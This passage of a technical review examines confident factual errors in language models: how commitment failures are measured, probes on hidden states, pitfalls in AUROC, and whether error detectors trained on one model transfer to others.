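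*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers high-confidence errors more broadly, using "delusion" for high-belief hallucinations. Simhi and colleagues point out that such errors may come from wrong or missing knowledge, which their own test excludes. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model lacked the right knowledge or failed to use it.

### Probability on the right answer

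The six-answer test infers knowledge from a model's output under another prompt. Another method is to measure how much probability the model gave the right answer when it produced the wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 18 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned.

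An answer can have several accepted names, which may start with different tokens. Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of all these first tokens:

mass on the right answer = Σ P(token | question), summed over the first tokens of its accepted names

In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C". Including small probabilities for other forms of the right answer, the total is 0.501. The most probable single token is "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.312. Software that always picks the most probable token therefore produces the wrong answer, even though the right one has a higher total probability.

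The model assigned "Mos", the first token of its wrong answer, a probability of only 0.312, so this was not a confident error. Repeated sampling would expose it, because about half of the samples would begin with a token that fits the right answer. Grouping the answers by meaning would then probably rank the right one first.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2. Between 16% and 47% of the tuned models' errors were commitment failures. The table also shows the share of errors in which the first token, such as "Mos", matched no accepted name, and the average probability of the wrong token in those cases.

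| Instruction-tuned model | Questions answered correctly | Errors with mass of at least 0.2 on the right answer | Errors that also have a wrong first token | Probability of that wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.0% | 17% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.6% | 26% | 5.7% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
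| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% | 28% | 7.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

The cathedral example is atypical because the wrong token had only 0.62 times the probability mass on the right answer. In the median case with a wrong first token, that token had 1.65 times the mass on the right answer in the tuned Qwen2.5-72B and 1.45 times in the tuned Llama-3.1-70B, so adding up the right answer's spellings would not have changed the outcome. When Yeom and colleagues picked the most probable group of tokens instead of the most probable token, they corrected about 2% of the cases with a wrong first token in the two largest tuned models and 6% to 7% in their base versions.

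In Qwen3.5-9B, commitment failures occurred mainly because the right answer had less total probability, and the scattering of that probability over different forms of the answer played only a small part. The paper's abstract nonetheless attributes the failures to scattering, based on a comparison with correct responses in which the right answer also had a total probability of at least 0.2. The most probable form of the right answer averaged 0.26 when the model began with a wrong token and 0.78 when it answered correctly. But the total probability of the right answer differed by about as much, at about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the successes, and one form typically held about 98% of it in the failures.

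### Shared first tokens

About 80% of commitment failures begin with a token that fits the right answer and then go wrong. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, a model answers "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if it comes entirely from the singer, so a model that had learned nothing about Adam Smith could appear to have the right answer available. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish such a model from one that does have the answer available.

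For 840 questions, the tuned Qwen3.5-9B put at least 0.8 of its probability on tokens matching the right answer, yet it still got about 31% of them wrong. These roughly 262 errors make up about two fifths of its 667 commitment failures. A wrong first token can rarely be chosen when matching tokens have that much probability, so in nearly all of these cases the model must have gone wrong later in the answer.

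Grading may also inflate the count. In the largest tuned models, 77% to 83% of the errors that start with a matching token also have a second token that fits an accepted name. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" in place of George Washington, but the grading rule accepts any response that contains an accepted name, so this one should have counted as correct. It is unclear what the real cases look like. Some could be right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names, such as a title with one word changed. That would also fit these models' near certainty about the second token, where the average entropy was 0.05 to 0.10.

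The cases with a wrong first token are better evidence that the model had the right answer available, but they make up only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' errors. Even this evidence is uncertain, since a token such as "C" or "Saint" can begin many names. The claim that models have the answer in up to 47% of their errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for it.

### Size and instruction tuning

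As instruction-tuned models get larger, the average probability they give a wrong first token rises from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models it stays near 0.30. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes errors more confident, with a greater effect in larger models, and that size alone does not. By their account, tuning concentrates probability on a single answer, whether right or wrong. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this explanation.

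The best evidence comes from comparing base and tuned versions, because this holds size and family fixed. At about 70 billion parameters, the wrong-token probability is 0.57 for the tuned Qwen model and 0.31 for the base model. For Llama, it is 0.49 for the tuned model and 0.33 for the base model. Each of the four models has between 114 and 210 cases.

The trend with size is less secure:

- The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the other four. Within Qwen3.5, the probability rises from 0.31 to 0.44, and the last step to 0.57 could reflect different training as well as size.
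- The Llama models also mix two generations. Within Llama-3.2, the probability rises from 0.33 at 1 billion parameters to 0.43 at 3 billion, but within Llama-3.1 it rises only from 0.46 at 8 billion to 0.49 at 70 billion.
- The base models are not entirely flat. Llama's rise from 0.26 to 0.33, which is a little under half of the increase in the tuned versions.
- Base models often write filler before they answer, so the first token may not belong to the answer at all. Three of the base Qwen models supply only 9 to 34 cases each.

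An error counts as a commitment failure only if the right answer has a probability mass of at least 0.2, so the wrong first token can have at most 0.8. These averages therefore exclude every error that starts with a wrong token at 0.9 or above. They show that moderately confident errors became more confident, but not how often a tuned model gives nearly all of its probability to a false answer.

Tao and colleagues found that tuning improved the calibration of Qwen3 models. This doesn't contradict Yeom and colleagues' result, which covers only errors and only the first token. A tuned model could give its wrong answers higher probabilities and still have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) if it also answered more questions correctly and gave those answers suitably high probabilities.

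Larger models still made fewer errors overall. On 3,000 questions, the tuned Llama models made 2,559 errors at 1 billion parameters and 1,659 at 70 billion, while commitment failures with a wrong first token rose from 84 to 170. A user of the larger model would see fewer false answers, but in more of them the right answer would have been a strong alternative.

### Answers that are decodable but not given

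Output probabilities show only the end of a model's computation. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer at earlier layers of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five Qwen3 base models with up to 14 billion. Each model answered 500 questions about people, places and works.

One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there, and gives every token a score. Each answer's score is the highest that its first token gets at any middle layer. The right answer counts as readable if its score beats every one of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. If the scores were unrelated to the truth, the right answer would beat all eight wrong answers about 11% of the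 time.

They repeated the test with two trained methods of reading hidden states and compared one of them with a control trained on random labels. In a substantial fraction of failures, the right token was readable from the hidden states but the model selected another. The test compared the right token with only a handful of alternatives, so the result doesn't mean that this token was the model's leading candidate at any layer.

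Ruscio and Thompson describe the failure in terms of a margin at the last layer:

margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

The right token's probability divided by the wrong token's is e raised to the margin. At a margin of −3, the wrong token is about 20 times as probable as the right one, for example 0.90 against 0.045. The right answer can therefore be readable in both a narrow failure and a confident error, with the only difference being how far its probability falls below the wrong answer's. The study does not separate these two cases, so it provides limited evidence about confidence.

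The researchers edited the last hidden state to test whether weak support for the right token explains the failures. They raised the support for the right token to its median level in the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this put the right token first in more than half of the failures.

The edit can fail because tokens share directions in the hidden state, so raising one token's score also changes the scores of others. Suppose the right token scores 10 and its rival 13, and the edit adds 5 to the right token, bringing it to 15. If the rival gains a fifth as much, it reaches 14 and falls behind, but if it gains half as much, it reaches 15.5 and stays ahead. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate in advance which failures would persist for this reason.

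When the edit corrected the first token, it rarely corrected the full answer, which is further reason to doubt that a model knows the answer just because its first token matches.

Their comparison of prompts is more closely related to CHOKE. For the same question, they found one prompt format that led to the right answer and another that led to a wrong one. They then copied internal activity from the successful run into the late layers of the failing run, which increased support for the right token. The wording of a prompt can thus affect how strongly a fact influences the output. An extraction error in an earlier version of the paper distorted several figures and one conclusion, so numbers quoted from that version are unreliable.

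### From 72 billion parameters to closed models

These experiments show that several open model families make confident errors on recallable facts, and that these errors survive instruction tuning. Closed models are also tuned, which is a reason to look for the same errors in them, but the experiments can't be used to predict how common those errors are. For example, suppose the trend in Yeom and colleagues' data continued, with each similar proportional increase in model size raising the average probability of wrong first tokens by as much as the last one did. For a tuned model of about 600 billion parameters, that average would be 0.52 when extrapolated from the Llama results and 0.70 from the Qwen results. These estimates differ by more than the whole rise in Llama from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

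Closed models also differ in more than parameter count, which developers don't usually publish. Later training varies between companies, and many current models reason at length before answering, whereas the models in these experiments answered immediately. Reasoning might recover a fact that an immediate answer misses, or it might lead the model to a false answer.

Yeom and colleagues say they cannot verify their pattern in closed models without access to first-token probabilities. A partial test is possible with GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, which have returned the 20 most probable tokens. An outsider could add up the probabilities of the tokens that fit the right answer and compare the three models, whose order by size is clear even though their exact sizes are unknown. The test would reveal little about a reasoning model, because the first token of its final answer usually repeats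 a conclusion it has already written.

Even a well-established rate of confident errors in open models would not show which questions a closed model gets wrong. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of open models on questions that both could answer and found that the two models' errors had a Jaccard similarity of only 9% to 16%. A list of Llama's confident errors is therefore a poor guide to Gemma's, let alone a closed model's.

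The prompt experiment needs only text, so an outsider can run it on a closed model. The model would pass the same knowledge test by giving six right answers to the plain question. The outsider could then sample answers repeatedly under an altered prompt to measure how consistent any wrong answer is. Showing with 95% confidence that this consistency is above 0.9 would require the same wrong answer 29 times in a row.

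## Whether internal signals in open models reveal confident errors

If a model gives the same false answer almost every time and with high probability, neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling will reveal the error. In an open model, researchers can also examine the hidden states, which might contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the output. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on these states, often distinguish wrong answers from right ones. But most published scores combine confident errors with hesitant ones, which can also be detected from the output, so these scores don't show how well probes detect confident errors alone.

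### Building a probe

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, built probes for four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their procedure is typical:

1. Ask the model questions from TriviaQA or from SciQ, a set of science questions, and keep the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable token.
2. Label each answer right or wrong. Tan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B do this and dropped refusals. Only one label in a sample of 300 disagreed with a human's.
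3. Record the hidden state at the last token, at every layer.
4. Train a separate classifier for each layer and keep the one that ranks answers best on a set of validation questions.
5. Measure that classifier's AUROC on new questions.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared many of the choices that affect how well a probe works, testing 19 kinds of internal signal on five open models and seven sets of questions under matched conditions. When training and test questions came from the same source, few signals beat a simple linear probe on raw hidden states, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe. Labels from a language model judge gave better probes than labels based on word overlap with the answer key. Prompts that asked for a one-sentence explanation generally made the probes worse, even though the models answered just as accurately.

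The training questions must also include some that are hard for the model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe trained on easy or memorised questions has no examples of uncertainty to learn from. Results also depend on which token and layer the probe reads. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes were better calibrated on hidden states from after the answer than on those from before it. Confidence was easiest to read in the middle layers, roughly 16 to 24, and calibration often got worse in the last ones.

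### Early studies

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a linear probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the AI developer Nous Research's forum, notes that they also fine-tuned the whole model. Their result therefore concerns what a model can learn about its own accuracy, which may be more than its hidden states contained before fine-tuning.

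Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states, and it learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted truth better than the probability of the statement alone. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reported that a model can encode the right answer internally yet keep giving a wrong one. They also found that probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others.

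Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. A trained probe needs no repeated sampling, but it can't solve the problem of confident errors. If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, so even a perfect probe would rate the answer as entirely safe.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

The most pessimistic results come from *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied hallucinations that misreport a supplied document. It mainly used RAGTruth, a dataset that covers question answering, summaries and text written from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that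 labelled every structured-data response a hallucination and every other response hallucination-free had an AUROC of 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.70 and the best of the more elaborate methods scored 0.75, so much of their apparent success could come from recognising the task. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the hidden states.

A linear probe trained to detect hallucinations scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but only 0.51 when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier finding that the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell to chance on negated sentences. The classifier seemed to have learned something closer to "true and contains no negation" than to truth.

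Probes for recalled facts transfer better than this, at least between similar kinds of question. Tan and colleagues trained probes on SciQ and tested them on TriviaQA, and did the reverse. These probes scored 0.86 to 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.86 to 0.96.

Srey and colleagues found that probes performed clearly worse on new datasets, especially when the type of task also changed. Raw hidden states lost much of their lead over more structured signals, such as the probabilities of the few most likely tokens or measures of how widely the hidden states spread. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. When the team applied probes trained on short questions to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects, some combinations of signal and subject performed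 close to chance. On average, the best of these probes were about as good as the best methods that need no training, including ones that sample five answers. Probes can therefore perform close to chance when the task changes greatly, but they don't generally do so for factual recall.

### How a high AUROC can hide missed confident errors

Suppose a model gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong. It is confident in 70 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and hesitant in the rest. A detector flags every hesitant answer and passes every confident one, so it has no information beyond the model's confidence. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer:

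| Wrong answer | Right answer | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | Confident | 5,600 | 1 | 5,600 |
| Hesitant | Hesitant | 2,400 | ½ | 1,200 |
| Confident | Confident | 1,400 | ½ | 700 |
| Confident | Hesitant | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The detector's overall AUROC of 7,500/10,000 = 0.75 looks respectable, yet it misses all 20 confident errors. When only those errors are compared with the right answers, its AUROC is 700/2,000 = 0.35, which is below chance because the detector ranks them as safer than the 30 hesitant right answers. When they are compared with only the 70 confident right answers, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

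The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = share of confident errors × AUROC on them + share of hesitant errors × AUROC on them

In this example, the overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.75. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on hesitant errors could be at chance on confident ones and still score 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86 overall. Many of the probe results above are in this range.

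### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues tested detectors separately on errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
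| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy, the best method that needs no training, fell to about chance or below on repeated errors, as expected from the worked example. The probes also did worse on these errors but stayed well above chance, even on an unfamiliar question set. This is the best evidence that hidden states contain information about confident errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal.

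Part of the probes' score could come from the design of the test. Tan and colleagues trained these probes on correct answers and repeated errors, and they do not report matching the correct answers for consistency. If some correct answers varied between samples, a probe could learn to treat perfect consistency as a sign of error, which would work in this dataset but not elsewhere. But this can't explain the whole result. For Mistral on SciQ, where semantic entropy had its lowest AUROC of 0.36, treating low entropy as the sign of error would give 0.64, and the probe scored 0.77.

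An error can also repeat across samples without having a probability near 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a single-token answer with a probability of 0.9 and one rival at 0.1 passes the 15-sample test about 83% of the time. An answer at 0.7 passes about 8% of the time. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from errors whose token probability was noticeably below 1, although average log-probability was a poor detector of the group as a whole.

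Repeated errors seem to matter more as models grow. Across nine tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of varying errors on SciQ fell sharply with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Even if a detector identified each kind of error as well in large models as in small ones, its overall AUROC would tend to fall as repeated errors made up more of the total.

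### Fabricated answers to unanswerable questions

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that probes failed on confident, repeatable fabrications. The study divides answers into four groups by whether they are consistent across samples and whether their token confidence is high. Errors that are both consistent and confident are called "entrenched."

Chauhan put 500 unanswerable questions to Llama-3-8B to produce such errors. In 92.8% of its replies, the model used none of the phrases that Chauhan's grading rule counted as doubt, and 62% of its replies fell in the entrenched group. Chauhan then tested linear probes that had been trained on TriviaQA to separate right answers from wrong ones. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

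| Layer (of 32) | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 (0.54–0.72) |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 (0.38–0.57) |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 (0.33–0.52) |

The last layer, which Chauhan had tested first in a compressed version of the model, was at chance in both versions. Layer 8 retained a weak signal that survived correction for testing four layers, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Chauhan therefore claims a universal blind spot only for output signals and the last layer.

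The experiment provides little evidence about factual errors. A reply counted as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know", and only 36 of the 500 did. The probe had learned to distinguish right trivia answers from wrong ones, but in the test it had to distinguish hedged replies from unhedged ones. None of the replies could state a correct fact. The test also covered all 500 replies, including the 38% outside the entrenched group.

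AUROC is also a poor measure for this test because it compares the replies only with one another. A probe that rated all 500 replies as far more suspect than ordinary correct answers would be an excellent warning system, but its AUROC could still be 0.5. A better test would mix the fabrications with confident, correct answers to ordinary questions.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

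*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what a model learns when it trains on its own successes and failures. The researchers trained each of ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. The training adjusted a linear probe on the last hidden state and a small set of weights added inside the model. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, out of the training data.

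They compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Output consistency measured how concentrated its probability was on any option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options ÷ log of the number of options)

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence estimate that followed consistency would be the same in both cases.

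Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's estimate and accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.73. But on academic and medical questions, the estimate usually correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Many questions that the model consistently answered wrong still received high confidence, so those errors went undetected even after training.

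In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the estimate for Qwen3.5-9B followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84 respectively. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on the other subjects, the estimates followed consistency again. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more the estimate resembled consistency rather than accuracy. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general signal of how settled their answers were, along with which kinds of question they get wrong in areas close to the training data.

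On unfamiliar subjects, the estimates still had a high correlation with accuracy, 0.81, so we can't conclude that they followed only consistency. Consistency alone could produce much of that correlation, though, because a competent model is usually right when its answers are consistent. Yax and colleagues didn't compare right and wrong answers at equal consistency, so their correlations can't show whether the estimates contained any information about accuracy beyond consistency.

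This result is less favourable to internal signals than Tan and colleagues', possibly because the designs differ. Yax and colleagues recorded hidden states before the answer, while Tan and colleagues used a token at its end. The training objectives also differed. When a model is trained to predict its accuracy over all questions, relying on consistency improves its predictions most, since consistency works for most questions. Consistency is of almost no use to a probe trained specifically on repeated errors, which has to rely on other signals.

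### Comparing hidden states with output signals

Even on hesitant errors, a probe's high AUROC doesn't establish that hidden states are needed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that probes should be compared with a detector that combines several output signals, and that earlier studies did not do this. The comparison should measure how much the hidden states add to those combined signals.

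Internal signals seem to help a little in detecting errors in reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of about 0.81, falling to 0.72 to 0.73 after controls. A classifier using only text features scored 0.77 to 0.78, and adding the probe's score raised this by about 0.04. A text classifier has less information to use in a recalled fact than in a chain of reasoning, so hidden states could add more when detecting factual errors.

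Some studies hold one measure of confidence roughly constant. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) had a model answer questions and then report whether it was confident, and trained probes only on the answers it called confident. From the middle layers onwards, the probes began to separate wrong answers from right ones. However, answers that the model calls confident can have very different token probabilities, and the probes might have detected only that difference.

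*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used token probability instead and kept only answers at 0.95 or above. Among these, agreement between repeated samples was almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy at the final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but it is itself an output signal, which outsiders could partly reconstruct from a list of the most probable tokens. The answers were also only loosely matched in confidence, because one at 0.95 leaves 50 times as much probability for other tokens as one at 0.999. The entropy may mainly have reflected where in that range each answer lay.

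*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on the geometry of hidden states, such as how widely those states spread, fail on errors that a model repeats confidently. Tan and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they come from a different method, probes trained on labelled errors.

A probe might also recognise hard questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing answers to different questions, then comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning helped little in comparing answers across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This same-question comparison is hard to apply to a fully repeated error, because the model never answers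 that question correctly under that prompt. Changing the prompt, as Simhi and colleagues did, can produce both right and wrong answers, but a probe might then detect the change of prompt instead of the error.

### A matched comparison

A decisive test would compare confident errors with right answers of nearly equal token probability, entropy and stated confidence. Researchers would ask an open model many thousands of recall questions, sample each answer repeatedly, and keep only answers that the model gave every time with a token probability above, say, 0.95. They would then pair each wrong answer with a right one that matches it on all three measures. The two questions should also be about the same subject, ask for the same type of answer and concern equally well-known people or things, so that detecting obscure topics would not help a probe.

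The researchers would train the probe on other subjects and fix its layer before looking at the test pairs. They would then measure the share of pairs in which the probe rates the wrong answer as more suspect. If hidden states contain nothing beyond the output signals and the matched features of the question, this share should be 50%. To check that the matching worked, they should also test on the same pairs a detector that combines all the output signals. If it scores well above 50%, the matching was too loose.

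Testing whether internal signals reveal confident errors requires many questions. With 400 pairs, each containing one confident error and one correct answer, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If 2% of the model's answers are confident errors, finding 400 takes 20,000 questions. Someone would also have to check every supposed error by hand. If one in five were really a correct answer marked wrong by a faulty answer key, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

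No study described here meets all of these conditions. Tan and colleagues isolated repeated errors but do not report comparing them with right answers of equal confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* matched right and wrong answers only roughly on probability, and Yax and colleagues measured consistency but did not match on it. Together, the results make it likely that hidden states contain some additional information about confident errors, at least on question types similar to the training data, but they don't establish how much.

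Even a clearly positive result might have limited practical value. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 30 are wrong, and a probe distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.8. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the right answers would raise about 49 false alarms and catch about 10 of the 30 errors.

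### From hidden states to stated confidence

An internal signal helps ordinary users only if it affects what the model tells them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with internal confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen answer option or, for free-form answers, as semantic entropy. Both are output signals, so the study does not test hidden states.

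When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on classification tasks, their ratings agreed only weakly with their option probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. The correlation was 0.48 when each data point was the average for one combination of model, task and prompt, largely because instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on both measures. Among the tuned models alone, this second correlation was practically zero. Their ratings and option probabilities were both often near the maximum, which left little variation to distinguish one question from another. Their stated confidence was also less well calibrated than that of base models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191.

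*Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 study, used the hidden states of eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. The study then trained each model to state the probe's score as its confidence. After training, stated confidence in models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the stated number.

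*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applies a similar method to reasoning models answering factual questions. A probe scores the model's written reasoning and answers, and the researchers replace each stated confidence with the probe's score. They then fine-tune the base version of the model on the edited text. Users don't need access to the finished model's hidden states, so a developer could use this method to make a closed model's stated confidence more informative.

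Kumaran's work suggests why retraining might be necessary. Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model chose to answer than of whether the answer was right, and rescaling the stated numbers would not link them more closely to correctness. Kumaran also shifted the hidden states of the open model Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the model later abstained.

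A model trained on a probe's scores also tends to miss the errors that the probe misses. A probe with an overall AUROC of 0.82 could score 0.9 on hesitant errors and 0.5, or chance, on confident ones if the confident ones made up a fifth of the total. A model trained on its scores would learn to express doubt about its hesitant guesses but would still express high confidence in the errors that other signals miss.

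## Using open models to check the answers of closed models

A developer can train probes on its own closed model, but outsiders can't because they have no access to its hidden states. Several research groups have therefore tried to detect one model's errors with tools built on another. They call this "transfer", a word that covers two procedures. The first is moving a probe, which means training it on one model's hidden states and then applying it to another's. The second is using a reader, which means applying a probe to the hidden states of one model (the reader) as it processes finished text from another (the writer). Outsiders can use a reader to check a closed model because this requires only the closed model's text, while moving a probe to that model would require its hidden states.

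### Moving a probe to another model

Conventional probes fail almost completely on models other than the one they were trained on. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on three open 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. Their hidden states have the same length, so a detector built for one can run on the others without conversion. The researchers trained three kinds of detector on each model, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Kossen and colleagues' probes for semantic entropy. The questions came from seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, conversation, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Every detector ranked answers well on the model it was trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

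In a larger test with eight models, the researchers trained detectors on two model families and tested them on the third. Four conventional detectors had average AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52. When the model stayed the same but the benchmark changed, the averages were 0.64 to 0.68. Changing the model therefore reduced performance more than changing the benchmark, although the training data also differed between the two tests.

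A likely reason is that models arrange information differently in their hidden states. Suppose two models store the same information about errors, but the second model's hidden states are a random rotation of the first's. The probe's weights w point in the direction that marks errors in the first model, but a different direction marks them in the second. The typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. With d = 4,096, a common value for models of this size, the overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the probe would pick up almost none of the signal.

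Such a rotation would not change the distances between hidden states. CHORD, Deng and colleagues' method, uses distances and other relations between tokens, layers and parts of the hidden state. Its average AUROC on unfamiliar families was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needs no training. A developer could use it to transfer a detector from an old model to a new one. But it needs the new model's hidden states, so it doesn't help anyone outside the company.

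### Readers for facts recalled from memory

Before these probes, Shrivastava and colleagues used Llama's token probabilities to estimate how much confidence to place in GPT models' answers in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023). Pesaranghader and Li's warning about using a second model's token probabilities applies to this method.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of readers on recalled facts. Five open models wrote long answers to prompts about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, such as people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported"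 or "insufficient information".

The researchers counted both of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true detail counted as an error if the search could not confirm it. In one check, a person independently looked up 50 entities and agreed with 84% of the labels. In another, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The procedure found 729 of them (81%) but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If the procedure flags obscure facts more often because they are harder to find online, a probe trained on these labels will partly learn to detect obscurity.

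The probe scores each token from its hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains a small set of weights added inside the model. These weights can change the answers if the probed model is also the one writing them, so the researchers had to limit their effect. This isn't a problem when the probe runs on a separate model that only reads the answers.

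Obeso and colleagues first tested each probe on its own model's text. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Text | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

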